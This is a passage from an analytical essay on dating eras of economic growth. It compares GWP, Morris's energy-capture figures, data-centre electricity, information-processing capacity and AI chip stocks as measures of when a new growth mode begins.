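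The fits cannot all be right. GWP is population times GWP per person, so if GWP per person became infinite in 2028, GWP would also become infinite that year, not in 2047. The fits contradict each other because each one models the growth of a series as depending only on that series.

### The argument from reinvestment

Roodman's reason for preferring GWP, which does not depend on how well the curves fit, is that output can drive its own growth. A society can spend part of its output on machines, schools, research and raising children, all of which increase later output. Population cannot drive its own growth by itself, because raising more people takes food and other goods, and a model of population alone leaves out the economy that produces them. A society cannot invest output per person, because it is a ratio. If two worlds both have an income of $1,000 per person, but one has ten million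 people and the other has a billion, the larger world has a hundred times as much to spend on research, and everyone in it can use the results. A model based on income per person predicts the same growth for both.

In his essay for Open Philanthropy, he uses round numbers to show how reinvestment makes growth accelerate. The example starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, which together produce one unit of output. Over a generation, investment adds one unit to each. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. Investment in the next generation is four times as large and adds four units to each input, raising each to 6. Output is then 6 × 6, or 36, so it has grown fourfold in the first generation and ninefold in the second. The acceleration depends on society investing some of its output in better technology.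 If technology had stood still, output would have doubled in each generation, which is steady exponential growth.

This is a good argument for setting a to 1 when studying what drives growth, but a weaker one when studying how well people live or how much they know. It also assumes that money produces ideas. In Charles Jones's model, the input is the number of people working on ideas, which would make population, or the part of it doing research, the quantity to use. Roodman acknowledges that economists use both assumptions.

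Size may not be the main influence either. In Jones's simulation, the number of new ideas per year rises 110,000-fold between 25,000 BCE and the twentieth century. Population growth accounts for a factor of 108, and old ideas helping people find new ones accounts for a factor of 4. The remaining factor of 245 comes from a rise in the share of output that goes to inventors, which Jones links to property rights. He adjusted that share to make the model match the population record, so it probably also reflects causes the model leaves out. But if he is roughly right, two economies with the same GWP could grow at very different rates, depending on how much of it they spend on new ideas.

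## Energy capture

Income figures from before 1800 rest largely on population estimates, but energy use leaves its own evidence. When people burn more wood, keep more animals and build larger houses, archaeologists can find the traces without knowing prices or the size of the population.

### What counts as energy capture

In *Social Development*, Morris (2010) counts food, fuel and raw materials as energy capture. Food includes feed for working animals and for animals raised for meat. Fuel includes wind and water power as well as wood, coal, oil, gas and nuclear power. Raw materials are those used in buildings, clothes, pots and metalwork. Morris expresses the total in kilocalories (kcal) per person per day. A kilocalorie is the "calorie" on a food label. Energy capture is one of four traits in his index of social development, alongside city size, war-making capacity and information technology.

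Food intake is only a small part of energy capture, and it can't grow much. People who eat much less than 2,000 kcal a day eventually become unable to work, and people who eat much more than 3,000 become obese. Growing one calorie of meat takes about ten calories of feed, but even a modern diet rich in meat comes to only about 10,000 kcal a day with feed included. The American total in 2000 was 230,000 kcal per person per day, equivalent to about 11 kilowatts of continuous power.

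Commercial energy is the fuel and electricity that people buy and sell. It leaves out the firewood and straw that peasants gathered for themselves. This matters a good deal for dating, because counting only coal and oil makes energy use seem to grow faster than it did. In Morris's rough breakdown, fossil fuel use in the leading Western economies rose from 7,000 to 41,000 kcal per person between 1800 and 1900, doubling every 39 years. Energy use from all sources rose from 38,000 to 92,000 kcal per person, doubling every 78 years.

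Useful energy is the heat, light and motion that remain after losses. An engine that turns 20% of the heat in its coal into motion does four times as much work with the same coal as one that turns 5%, but energy capture is unchanged. The International Energy Agency (IEA) first focused strongly on useful energy in its yearly outlook in 2026, according to Evans (2026), in *IEA*. Useful energy is closer to what people want from fuel, but estimating it for the distant past would require knowing the efficiency of hearths, oxen and mills.

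### Why not wages or output

Morris accepts that wages and output are better documented for modern economies, but he prefers energy for very long comparisons because it remains meaningful when people change how they live. Most ancient people worked on family farms and earned no wage. Most recorded wages from classical Athens are state pay. Only Babylon between 385 and 61 BCE has a detailed run of prices, and these fluctuated so much that isolated prices from other places may mislead. When the historian Walter Scheidel converted Roman wages into the wheat they could buy, the results for the city of Rome alone ranged from 15,500 to more than 43,000 kcal a day.

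Wages also depend on bargaining power. They surged after the Black Death, partly because lords failed to regain control over their workers. Morris thinks that energy per person in the leading region fell slightly in the same century, from 27,000 to 26,000 kcal, as trade and industry slumped, though he calls this a guess. English output per person rose by about a third after the plague, but England was then on the edge of the Western economy.

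Morris objects to using output because nobody has measured it for Rome. Historians estimate it by starting from the food people needed and adding 33% to 75% for everything else. The results range from about 7,400 to 12,600 kcal per person per working day. Morris considers this markup far too small for a society with large houses, plumbing and mass-produced pottery, and suggests about 400%. His own figure is therefore also a food estimate with a markup, so the disagreement is more about how much firewood, building material and pottery Romans used than about energy and output. His markup is better supported than the others because he compares it with fuel use in later farming societies and with archaeological finds.

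### The estimates for the Western core

Morris follows the "Western core", his term for the most developed part of the societies that descend from the first farmers of southwest Asia. The core moves from the eastern Mediterranean to Italy and back, then to northwest Europe and then to the United States. He starts from a 1971 diagram by the geoscientist Earl Cook, which shows typical energy use for six kinds of society but lists no sources. He then adjusts Cook's figures to fit the evidence for each period.

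| Date | Energy capture in the Western core (kcal per person per day) | Doubling time since the previous date (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 14,000 BCE | 4,000 | – |
| 1 CE | 31,000 | 4,700 |
| 1700 | 32,000 | 37,000 |
| 2000 | 230,000 | 105 |

Morris regards the Ice Age figure as the most reliable one before the eighteenth century. People needed about 2,000 kcal of food, and he argues that their huts, clothes and fires must have used roughly 2,000 more, because the remains would otherwise look much poorer or much richer than they do. The Roman figure is less certain, as estimates based on wages average about 25,000 kcal, give or take 12,000.

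He thinks the figure for 1700 is probably off by less than 10%. If energy use in 1700 had already been above 35,000 kcal, the rise to 38,000 by 1800 would have been too small to supply the new industries. If it had been below 30,000, it would have grown too little since 1400 to explain the expansion of trade, farming and forestry. Both arguments rely on the estimates for neighbouring dates, so they can't rule out an error that runs through the whole series. That kind of error matters little here, because doubling times stay the same if every figure is 20% too high. An error in a single period matters much more. If the 1700 figure is 10% too low, the doubling time since Rome falls from 37,000 years to about 9,000, and if it is 10% too high, people in 1700 used less energy than the Romans.

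Unlike income per person, energy per person rises clearly with farming, though gradually. In Morris's full table, it grows at a rate that would double it every 12,000 years between 14,000 and 10,000 BCE, every 5,500 years between 10,000 and 3000 BCE, and every 1,900 years over the next 1,500 years. This is compatible with the shorter skeletons of early farmers, because the gains came in houses and goods rather than food. However, the pace is partly Morris's judgement, since he was estimating the values between 4,000 kcal in the Ice Age and 23,000 in 500 BCE.

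### Total energy dates the eras differently

Multiplying energy per person by population gives total energy capture, just as multiplying income per person by population gives gross world product. The next table gives doubling times in years, using round population figures close to those of Roodman and DeLong: 4 million in 10,000 BCE, 170 million in the year 1, 600 million in 1700, 900 million in 1800, 1.6 billion in 1900 and 6.1 billion in 2000.

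| Period | Energy per person, Western core | World population | Product of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE–1 CE | 3,800 | 1,850 | 1,240 |
| 1–1700 | 37,000 | 930 | 910 |
| 1700–1800 | 400 | 170 | 120 |
| 1800–1900 | 78 | 120 | 47 |
| 1900–2000 | 76 | 52 | 31 |

If the industrial era begins when a series doubles in less than 200 years, it begins in the eighteenth century for total energy capture and in the nineteenth for energy capture per person. The growth rate of energy per person rises fivefold around 1800 and hardly changes around 1900, so this series has one sharp modern boundary. The growth rate of the total rises 2.5-fold around 1800 and another 1.5-fold around 1900, and the later rise is due almost entirely to faster population growth. Before 1700, growth in the total comes mostly from population. Population accounts for two-thirds of the total's growth between 10,000 BCE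 and the year 1, and that part is as uncertain as the estimates of ancient population.

Multiplying world population by energy use per person in the Western core overstates world energy use, because people elsewhere use less on average. Bayern Innovativ's *IEA sees rising demand for electricity worldwide* (2026) puts actual world energy use in 2025 at 655 exajoules (an exajoule is a billion billion joules). That is about 52,000 kcal per person a day, excluding food, or roughly a quarter of the American figure for 2000. The growth rate of the true total can still be bounded. Between 1700 and 2000, population doubled about every 90 years and the overstated total doubled every 48. Unless energy use per person rose faster in the world as a whole than in the core, the true total's doubling time was between those two figures.

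The date of rapid growth also depends on the choice of core. Morris's figures for the most developed part of East Asia are 36,000 kcal in 1800, 49,000 in 1900 and 104,000 in 2000. Energy per person there grew at a rate that would double it every 225 years in the nineteenth century and every 92 years in the twentieth, so rapid growth arrived about a century later than in the West.

### The Roman peak

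Between 400 BCE and 1 CE, energy per person in the Western core rose by 29%, which implies a doubling time of about 1,100 years. If this trend had continued, energy per person would have reached 62,000 kcal by about 1100 CE, but it was only 26,000. Energy use had fallen by a fifth by 700 and did not pass the Roman peak until the seventeenth century.

The rise and fall also appear in lead pollution in bogs and ice cores, and in the number of shipwrecks from each century. Both fall much more steeply than Morris's estimates, because people went on cooking and gathering wood while metalworking and sea trade shrank. Someone dating eras by lead or shipwrecks would find a collapse where total energy use shows a moderate decline. Egypt and Iraq probably declined only slightly, so a series for either would barely show a boundary.

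Survivors of the Black Death in England were better off, but Rome does not fit this Malthusian pattern. Morris describes population, houses, trade and stature declining together between 200 and 700, and he thinks a plague in the 160s began the decline. The loss of cities, roads and trade apparently outweighed the gain in land per person.

Scholars dispute how high the peak was. The energy scholar Vaclav Smil wrote that Americans use thirty to fifty times as much energy as Romans did, which Morris calculates would put Rome at only 4,600 to 7,700 kcal. If so, energy per person doubled every 600 to 830 years between Rome and 1700, and most of the pre-industrial rise came after Rome. Morris replies that Smil's figure for Roman energy other than food is about an eighth of Smil's own estimate for eighteenth-century northwest Europe, and that the surviving houses and goods don't support so large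 a gap. His objection is persuasive, but the series cannot give precise dates for the ancient world when one expert's figure is at least four times another's.

### Coal before higher wages

Before coal, people obtained nearly all their energy from the land, as food, animal feed and wood. Land used to grow fuel could not also grow grain. Morris thinks this limited even the most advanced farming societies to roughly the Roman level of energy capture, until British entrepreneurs learned in the eighteenth century to turn the heat of burning coal into motion.

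Wages were slow to reflect this. In the reconstruction Morris uses, they probably fell in the late eighteenth century and grew only slowly until 1830. Energy per person in the core rose by 19% over the eighteenth century, so it moved before wages but not before output. At the rate Crafts and Mills found for 1707 to 1822, British output per person grew by about 31% in a century.

The mix of fuels changed more than the total, but also late. Fossil fuels supplied about 18% of the core's energy in 1800 and 45% in 1900. If fossil fuels and other sources had each kept growing at their nineteenth-century rates, fossil fuels would have begun to supply more than half around 1917. By the dominance rule, the fossil-fuel era starts then, close to the 1903 date that Hanson's sum of exponentials gives for industry.

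The nineteenth-century figures also have problems. Morris argues that much of the century's industrial output replaced wood and muscle, which would explain why energy capture grew more slowly than industry. But his breakdown shows energy from plant materials other than food rising from 25,000 to 43,000 kcal per person. Part of that rise may come from the changing core, which was British in 1800 but included the northeastern United States by 1900. He also gives the century's growth in total energy per person as 242%, but a rise from 38,000 to 92,000 kcal is 142%.

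### Muehlhauser's six measures

Muehlhauser's *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?* tracks energy per person from 1000 BCE to 2000 CE alongside five other series: life expectancy at birth, output per person, the share of people in extreme poverty, the share living in a democracy, and Morris's score for war-making capacity. Muehlhauser chose the six as measures of human well-being and power, to see how the changes around the industrial revolution compared with earlier ups and downs.

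The changes after industrialization were far larger. World life expectancy may have varied by about 5 years before industrialization, but its peak by 2000 was about 36 years above the pre-industrial peak. In DeLong's quality-adjusted figures, output per person stayed between about $90 and $200 until 1800, then reached $679 in 1900 and $6,539 in 2000. Muehlhauser places the bend in many of the worldwide curves between about 1800 and 1880, at the end of Britain's industrial revolution or shortly after it.

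The agreement among these six series is weaker evidence for the date than it seems. The poverty estimates start in 1820, and Muehlhauser filled in the earlier period with a gently rising line, as he did for early life expectancy. Two of the series come from Morris. Most of the charts use ordinary rather than logarithmic scales, so even steady exponential growth would look flat for a long time and then steep.

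None of the six tracks the size of the world economy or population. Their shared nineteenth-century date therefore does not contradict the eighteenth-century date from total energy, which results from population growth. They also do not cover the arrival of farming, which happened thousands of years before the charts begin. The comparison does support the narrower conclusion that large and lasting improvements in the typical person's life came after 1800.

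### Growth without more energy since the 1970s

Energy and output per person rose together in the leading economies for most of the industrial era, then diverged in the 1970s. Cook's diagram already put people in the richest societies of that time at 230,000 kcal a day, the same as Morris's figure for Americans in 2000. By US government statistics, energy use per person fell by about 15% between 1973 and 2019, while output per person roughly doubled.

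A simple identity shows what changed:

output per person = energy per person × output per unit of energy

Over those 46 years, American output per person grew by about 1.5% a year. Energy per person fell by about 0.35% a year, so output per unit of energy must have grown by nearly 1.9% a year. Engines, furnaces and buildings wasted less, and more spending went on services that need little fuel. Rich countries also imported more of the goods that take a lot of energy to make, which moved the energy use abroad without reducing it.

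World totals, in which imports cancel out, show a milder version of the same pattern. The IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) reports that world energy demand grew by 1.3% in 2025, slightly below the average for the previous decade. Population grew by a little over 0.8%, so energy per person grew by about 0.5%, and would double in roughly 150 years at that rate. Gross world product per person grew at more than three times that rate in 2019.

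Dating eras by energy per person would imply that the industrial mode ended in rich countries half a century ago. Flat energy use is therefore poor evidence that no new mode has begun, because people could be getting more value from each unit of energy rather than using more of it. A sustained jump in energy growth would still be strong evidence of a large change, because it would require power stations, mines and machines.

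### Data centres

Data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI systems, are the obvious place to look for such a jump. They used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. That was 17% more than in 2024, and at that rate consumption would double in less than four and a half years. Electricity use in data centres built mainly for AI rose by 50%.

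The world total barely reflects this. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* puts world electricity use in 2025 at 28,600 TWh, so data centres accounted for 1.7% of it. Their use grew by about 70 TWh in a year when total use grew by about 800, by the figures in the IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*. Their electricity was only about 0.3% of the world's energy use. Counting the heat that power stations lose in generating it might double or triple that share, but it would still be below 1%. Data centres' energy use can therefore grow very fast for years without much effect on the total.

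The IEA projects that data centres will use 950 TWh in 2030, or about 3% of the world's electricity. In November, the agency was still warning that their demand could double, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). Shortages of chips, grid connections and generating equipment make much faster growth before 2030 less likely, though the agency sees more room for it afterwards.

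National figures show the change sooner than world figures. American electricity use grew by 2% in 2025, more than three times its average rate over the previous decade, and data centres accounted for about half of the increase. Data centres alone therefore added about 1%, more than all uses combined added in an average year of that decade. American electricity use might soon show a trend break that does not appear in the world energy series.

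Economic growth from AI would also raise energy use outside data centres, but the IEA expects the effect to be small because most of the extra growth would come in rich countries and in services that need relatively little energy. It estimates that world energy demand in 2035 would be 1% to 4% higher with this growth than without it. The estimate comes from adding up productivity gains task by task, so it describes faster growth in the present economy and not a new growth mode.

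Even within data centres, electricity is a poor measure of how much work the machines do. The agency finds that the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year. If the energy needed for every task fell tenfold, 50% more electricity would be enough for 15 times as many tasks. The mix of tasks is also changing, and generating video or working through a long problem step by step can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text reply.

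## Information-processing capacity

Electricity use is a poor guide to how much work computers do, so researchers also measure that work directly. This approach suits the view that people sped up growth by getting better at handling knowledge, first with writing and printing and later with machines. But "information processing" covers several quantities that grow at very different rates, and world totals for most of them go back only to 1986.

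### Three quantities, with or without brains

In *How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute* (2012), Martin Hilbert and Priscila López separate storage, communication and computation. Storage moves information through time, as a book does; communication moves it through space, as a telephone call does; and computation transforms it by some procedure, such as adding up a column of figures. Hilbert and López measure storage and communication in bits and computation in instructions per second. Nobody has a reliable way to convert between these units, so the three quantities cannot be meaningfully added together.

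A researcher also has to decide whether to count machines alone or machines and brains together. Hilbert and López leave brains out because people think and speak about as much as they did thousands of years ago. That is reasonable when measuring capacity per person, or humanity's total capacity over two decades. Over longer periods, the total capacity of human brains has grown with the population, which is about 2,000 times as large now as in 10,000 BCE.

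Information-processing capacity does not help to date farming, whether the series counts only machines or also includes brains. A machine-only series is zero throughout the Stone Age. If brains are included, the series is proportional to population until very recently, so it gives the same dates and relies on the same weak sources.

### Scoring literacy

Morris's index of social development includes a score for information technology that covers periods before machines. Morris first divides adult men by their skill with words and numbers. He gives 0.5 points for each 1% of men who can read and write connected prose, 0.25 for each 1% who can manage a simple sentence, and 0.15 for each 1% who can write a name or do very simple sums. He then adds a score for women, which he guesses as a fraction of the men's score, and multiplies the total by a number for the speed and reach of the available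 technology.

Morris sets the multiplier at 2.5 for the electronic media of 2000, 0.05 for the electrical media of 1900 and 0.01 for everything earlier. For the Western core in 2000, he gives men and women 50 points each, and multiplying the total by 2.5 gives 250, the highest score his index allows for any trait. He bases the other two multipliers on his sense that capacity grew about fivefold in the nineteenth century and fiftyfold in the twentieth. He knew of no earlier attempt to estimate the twentieth-century increase.

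| Date | Score for the Western core | Doubling time since the previous date (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1500 | 0.05 | – |
| 1600 | 0.07 | 210 |
| 1700 | 0.14 | 100 |
| 1800 | 0.29 | 95 |
| 1900 | 3.19 | 29 |
| 2000 | 250 | 16 |

If an era begins when a series doubles in less than 200 years, the era based on information-processing capacity begins in the seventeenth century. That is earlier than the date based on population or GWP, and about two centuries earlier than the date based on energy per person in the same region. It would fit Hanson's guess that scientific communication, more than factories, drove the industrial mode. The multiplier does not change between 1600 and 1800, so the early date comes entirely from literacy and numeracy, for which historians have fairly good European evidence from 1600 onwards. Rounding could still push the boundary back a century, because a score of 0.05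 may be rounded from anything between 0.045 and 0.055.

The later acceleration comes mostly from Morris's judgement. Skills rose only 2.2-fold in the nineteenth century and 1.6-fold in the twentieth, and the rest of the increase comes from the multipliers he chose for media. If he had assumed that media improved 5,000-fold in the twentieth century instead of fiftyfold, the score's doubling time for that century would be about 8 years instead of 16. Morris gives printing no multiplier of its own because he thinks it mainly made texts cheaper and more plentiful. He also tries a variant that doubles the multiplier for 1500 through 1800, which makes the score grow about 2.5-fold in the fifteenth century and lengthens the nineteenth-century doubling time from 29 to 41 years.

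He considered using Moore's Law, which he describes as a doubling of the cost-effectiveness of storing and retrieving information every 18 months since 1950. With a score of 250 points in 2000, this rate would put the score for 1970 below 0.01, the lowest he can record. He rejects the implication that information technology was too primitive to measure at the time of the moon landings. New media have also not replaced speech and writing, so an index based on computers alone would miss most of what people were using.

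The ancient scores are too coarse to date eras of growth. Purely oral cultures score zero by definition, partly because Morris sees no way to compare them, so the arrival of farming doesn't change the score. For most of the period from 2200 to 500 BCE, he assumes that about 1% of men were fully literate, 2% could keep records, and another 1% to 2% could write their names and do the sums their trade required. He scores this at 0.02, which under his own weights requires counting the record-keepers as fully skilled. That classification is debatable, and counting them as medium-skilled would give about 0.012, which rounds to 0.01, half his score.

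### Four doubling times in one inventory

Direct estimates of capacity exist for recent decades. In *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information*, Hilbert and López (2011) tracked 60 technologies from 1986 to 2007, including newspapers, vinyl records, X-ray films, hard disks and mobile phones. They estimated how many of each existed and how much information each could handle.

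| Quantity | Growth (% a year) | Doubling time | Increase over 21 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose computing | 58 | 18 months | 15,000-fold |
| Two-way telecommunication | 28 | 34 months | 180-fold |
| Storage | 23 | 40 months | 77-fold |
| Broadcasting | 6 | 12 years | 3.4-fold |

"Information" therefore has no single doubling time. The fastest of the four quantities doubled about eight times in the time the slowest took to double once. Even adding the two kinds of communication, which share a unit, is misleading. In 2007 people received about 1.9 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion trillion bytes) through broadcasting and exchanged only 0.065 zettabytes by telephone, internet and other two-way channels. The total was growing by less than 7% a year, so the spread of the internet and mobile phones hardly affected it. If each had kept growing at its own rate, two-way traffic would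 have overtaken broadcasting around 2025. The dominance rule would date a new era in communication from then, decades after the technology appeared.

Counting bits gives more weight to pictures and sound than to text. In the second part of their 2012 article, Hilbert and López calculate that a spoken word carries about 750 times as much information as a written one, because a voice also conveys tone, speed and something about the speaker. A minute of television carries as much information as at least 7.75 million written words. When people switch from reading the news to watching it, the number of bits rises sharply, although they may learn no more about the world.

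Hilbert and López also adjust their estimates of storage and communication for better compression, which removes the predictable parts of a file. In their example, a megabyte of disk space used for video in 1986 held a sixtieth of the information it could hold in 2007. Over the period, better compression tripled, on average, what a given internet connection could carry. They don't adjust computation for better software, which lets the same chip do more, because nobody has records of which procedures the world's computers run and how often. The 58% figure therefore covers only hardware and understates the growth in what computers could do.

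The measured growth of computing capacity also depends on which devices are counted. Hilbert and López made one estimate for general-purpose computers, which include personal computers, servers, games consoles, phones and pocket calculators, and another for chips built for one kind of task, such as controlling a washing machine or drawing the image on a screen. In their revised figures, general-purpose capacity grew by 61% a year and specialised capacity by 86%. The general-purpose share of the total fell from 41% in 1986 to 3% in 2007.

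Total capacity of both kinds rose about 270,000-fold. It doubled about every 17 months from 1986 to 1993, every 13 months from 1993 to 2000 and every 12 months from 2000 to 2007. Part of that acceleration comes from the changing mix, since a total grows faster as its fastest-growing part becomes a larger share of it. A researcher could easily mistake the effect of the mix for a change in the underlying technology.

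### The break around the Second World War

Two decades is too short a period to show when rapid growth in computing began. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus 2007) assembles performance and cost data for 253 devices, from mechanical adding machines to modern computers. Its unit of computing power is the speed of a person who, working by hand, adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies two in 80 seconds.

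By this measure, computing improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion from manual calculation to the early 2000s, depending on the standard used. The higher figure is only five or six doublings above the lower one, or about nine years of improvement at the post-war pace.

Nordhaus finds a major break in the trend around the Second World War, when engineers moved from gears to relays and then to vacuum tubes. The 2001 version of *The Progress of Computing* estimates that efficiency rose perhaps tenfold in the century before the war, which implies a doubling time of about 30 years. It estimates that computing power grew by 55% a year from 1940 to 2001, doubling every 19 months. The 2002 version gives an average of 30% to 35% a year since 1900, which is far above the pre-war rate and well below the post-war one.

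The measurements before and after the break differ somewhat. For the early machines, Nordhaus uses the time needed for addition, since most of them could do little else. For machines built from about the war until the mid-1970s, he uses a formula that also accounts for memory and other features, and for later ones he uses tests on complex tasks. He links these measures into one series, so part of the change around the war could come from the change in measure. But a speed-up from 30 years to 19 months is too large for that to be the main explanation.

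A count of machines gives an earlier date. Nordhaus estimates that manufacturers had made about 690 calculating machines by 1880, 8,200 by 1900 and 910,000 by 1920. The cumulative number doubled about every six years from 1880 to 1900 and every three years from 1900 to 1920. In a 1909 test by the manufacturer Burroughs, a clerk using one of its machines added columns of figures six times as fast as by hand. The world's total capacity for mechanical arithmetic was therefore growing by more than 25% a year decades before the war, although each machine was improving only slowly. Total capacity may have had its own break in the 1890s, separate from the wartime break in computer performance.

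Other researchers have not produced a fully independent check of Nordhaus's data. Hilbert and López cite him among their sources for computer speeds, and Coyle and Hampton (2023) used his data workbook in their study of more recent progress in computing.

### The world's stock of AI chips

For its *AI Chip Sales* database, the research group Epoch AI estimates how many specialised AI chips the main designers have sold. It converts these into equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip, so a chip that can perform 2.3 times as many simple operations a second as an H100 counts as 2.3 H100s. The comparison uses peak speeds from specifications, which chips do not always reach.

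In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that total AI chip sales had reached about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. This total had tripled during the year, a doubling time of under eight months. Perhaps only 12 to 16 million were running then, because new chips take months to install.

Growth in new sales seems to have slowed. In January 2026 Epoch AI fitted a trend to quarterly sales since 2022 and found that they had grown 3.3-fold a year, with a 90% range of 2.7 to 4.1. Its latest estimate, published in October, treats the surge after the release of ChatGPT separately. In that estimate, the capacity added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months.

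These figures are for additions to the stock, and the stock's own growth rate adjusts with a lag. If the stock tripled to 20 million in 2025, buyers added about 13 million that year. Adding 2.5 times as many in 2026 would bring the stock to about 53 million, or 2.7 times its 2025 level. If additions kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock would gradually approach the same growth rate.

That is about twice as fast as general-purpose computing grew between 1986 and 2007, measured by doubling times. Computing as a whole may not have sped up, because AI chips are only one part of it and started from a small base. A longer series for Nvidia alone, also from Epoch AI, shows total computing power growing about 2.3-fold a year since 2019.

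### Adding brains to machines

Counting brains and machines together requires an estimate of what a brain can do. Hilbert and López use the maximum number of nerve impulses in a brain, about 10^17 a second. They calculate that all general-purpose computers in 2007 executed 6.4 × 10^18 instructions a second, which equals the maximum for 64 people if each impulse counts as one instruction. Hilbert stresses in an interview for Scientific American's *Down in the Data Dumps* that performing as many operations as a brain does not make a computer as intelligent as one.

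There were about 6.7 billion people in 2007, so machines' capacity had to grow about 100 million-fold to match theirs. That takes 27 doublings, or 40 years at 18 months each, so machines would catch up in 2047. Hilbert told the magazine that this could happen by the end of the century, which leaves room for growth to slow considerably.

A thousandfold change in the assumed capacity of a brain moves the crossing by about ten doublings, because 2^10 is 1,024. The next table shows the effect for the general-purpose computers of 2007 and the AI chips of 2025. The calculations use 2 × 10^15 operations a second for an H100, roughly its specification, and hold population constant.

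| Assumed capacity of one brain (operations a second) | General-purpose computers, doubling every 18 months from 2007 | AI chips, doubling every 9 months from the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 2032 | 2029 |
| 10^17 | 2047 | 2036 |
| 10^20 | 2062 | 2044 |

Ten doublings take 15 years in the middle column and seven and a half in the last one. The faster machine capacity grows, the less the date depends on the capacity of a brain. If spending on chips stopped growing, yearly additions would grow only as fast as the amount of computing a dollar buys, which Epoch AI estimates is rising by about 30% a year. Capacity would eventually double only every 2.6 years, and the same uncertainty about the brain would make the date uncertain by 26 years.

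A thousandfold is also a modest range, because a brain's capacity depends on the task, and so does the date when machines overtake brains. Machines passed brains in arithmetic long ago. If everyone alive added five-digit numbers at Nordhaus's rate of one sum every seven seconds, humanity would complete about 1.2 billion sums a second, fewer than an ordinary personal computer can do. To run a household or a company, machines may need far more operations than a count of nerve impulses suggests, or they may lack the right software, however fast they are.

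The combined series can show a new growth mode before the crossing even if both components grow at constant rates. If a brain is worth 10^17 operations a second, population grows by 0.83% a year and AI chip capacity multiplies 2.5-fold a year, then total capacity grows by about 0.8% in 2026, almost all of it from population. It grows by 1.5% in 2031, 5% in 2033, 23% in 2035 and 45% in 2036. The total would appear to enter a new growth mode abruptly in the mid-2030s, entirely because it adds a small, fast-growing component to a large, slow-growing one, as in Hanson's sum of exponentials. A series for AI chips alone would show no boundary in those years.

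### An input or a growth mode

Computing has grown very fast for decades without making the economy grow faster. At Nordhaus's rate, computing power rose more than 6,000-fold in the 20 years after 1975, yet Christiano's list shows world output doubling more slowly than before. Hilbert and López found that general-purpose computing grew nine times as fast as the world economy between 1986 and 2007. They put economic growth at 6% a year, well above the growth of inflation-adjusted output, so computing outpaced inflation-adjusted output by even more. Dating eras by computing would place the start of a new growth mode in the 1940s, but that mode has not yet appeared in output.

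On this view, raw capacity measures an input, and its growth doesn't create a new growth mode any more than rapid growth in the supply of a useful metal would. The comparison somewhat understates the importance of computers, which economists regard as an important source of productivity growth. An input that accounts for 1% of all costs and grows by 58% a year adds a substantial amount to yearly growth, roughly 0.6 percentage points. But computing helped keep economic growth near its usual pace and didn't raise it to a new one.

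Part of the reason may be that each doubling of computing power adds only a fixed amount to performance. *The Importance of (Exponentially More)* (2022) finds this pattern in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration, where computing power explains between 49% and 94% of the improvement. If a score starts at 50 and each doubling adds one point, a millionfold increase in computing power (about 20 doublings) raises it only to 70. Exponential growth in computing power then produces linear growth in performance, the pattern that Jones and colleagues find in productivity.

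Much of the capacity also went to tasks of little economic value. By 2007 graphics processors, which mainly drew images on screens, accounted for more of the world's computing capacity than any other kind of chip. A count of instructions gives equal weight to those used to draw a shadow in a video game and those used to design an aircraft wing.

The usual reply is that computing will change the pace of growth only once machines can substitute for thinking workers. Hanson's CES formula, (x^a + y^a)^(1/a), shows why substitution matters so much if x stands for brains and y for machines. Suppose each starts at 1, and machines then grow a millionfold while brains stay the same. If a is 1, their capacities add up, as in the calculation above, and combined capacity rises about half a millionfold. Hanson's fits used only positive values of a, but a negative value describes inputs that need each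 other. If a is −1, combined capacity starts at one half and rises almost to 1, which it can never pass because people remain the bottleneck.

For most of the computer age, the first case was closer to the truth. A faster computer finished the payroll sooner, but someone still had to decide what to calculate and what to do with the answer. On this reply, computing could still drive a new mode, but the case for using raw capacity to date one is weaker, because the relevant quantity is the change in *a*, which a count of operations does not measure. Adding brains and machines into one total assumes that machines can already substitute for people.

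The objection also doesn't rule out computing as the next mode, because Hanson's sum of exponentials would predict decades of rapid growth in computing without faster economic growth in the early stages of a new mode. But many activities grow fast for a while and then stall, so this pattern alone can't identify computing as the next mode.

Recent evidence suggests that substitution has begun in some kinds of work. In August 2026, 6% of new mathematics preprints credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. In November, Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. A measure based on what chips can accomplish is therefore already growing faster than one based on their specifications.

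The growth of AI computing also depends on the economy that pays for it. Epoch AI expected yearly spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of gross world product. The largest cloud companies had been raising their investment by about 70% a year. AI spending would reach 10% of world output in less than five years if all of it grew at that rate while output grew by 3% a year. Epoch AI concludes that the leading developers could not keep quadrupling their computing power each year for long unless AI dramatically sped up economic growth.

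## Which quantity an AI-driven mode would change first

The stock of AI chips tripled in 2025, while gross world product (GWP) grew by about 3.5%. AI is still such a small part of the world economy that even very fast growth in it barely changes the total. How soon a new growth mode appears in a series therefore depends on the new activity's share of that series.

### How one part speeds up the total

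If prices stay fixed, a total grows at the average of its parts' growth rates, with each part counting in proportion to its share:

growth of the total = s × n + (1 − s) × r

Here s is the new part's share of the total at the start of the year, n is the new part's yearly growth, and r is the growth of the rest.

Suppose the new part makes up 1% of output and doubles every year, while the rest grows by 3% a year. The new part adds 1 percentage point to growth and the rest adds 2.97, so output grows by about 4%. After about 3.6 years, the new part makes up 10% of output, and total growth is close to 13% a year. The table starts seven years earlier, when the new part made up 0.01% of output.

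| Years from the start of the example | New part's share of output | Growth of the total over the next year |
|---|---|---|
| −7 | 0.01% | 3.01% |
| 0 | 1% | 4.0% |
| 3.6 | 10% | 12.7% |
| 6.9 | 50% | 51.5% |
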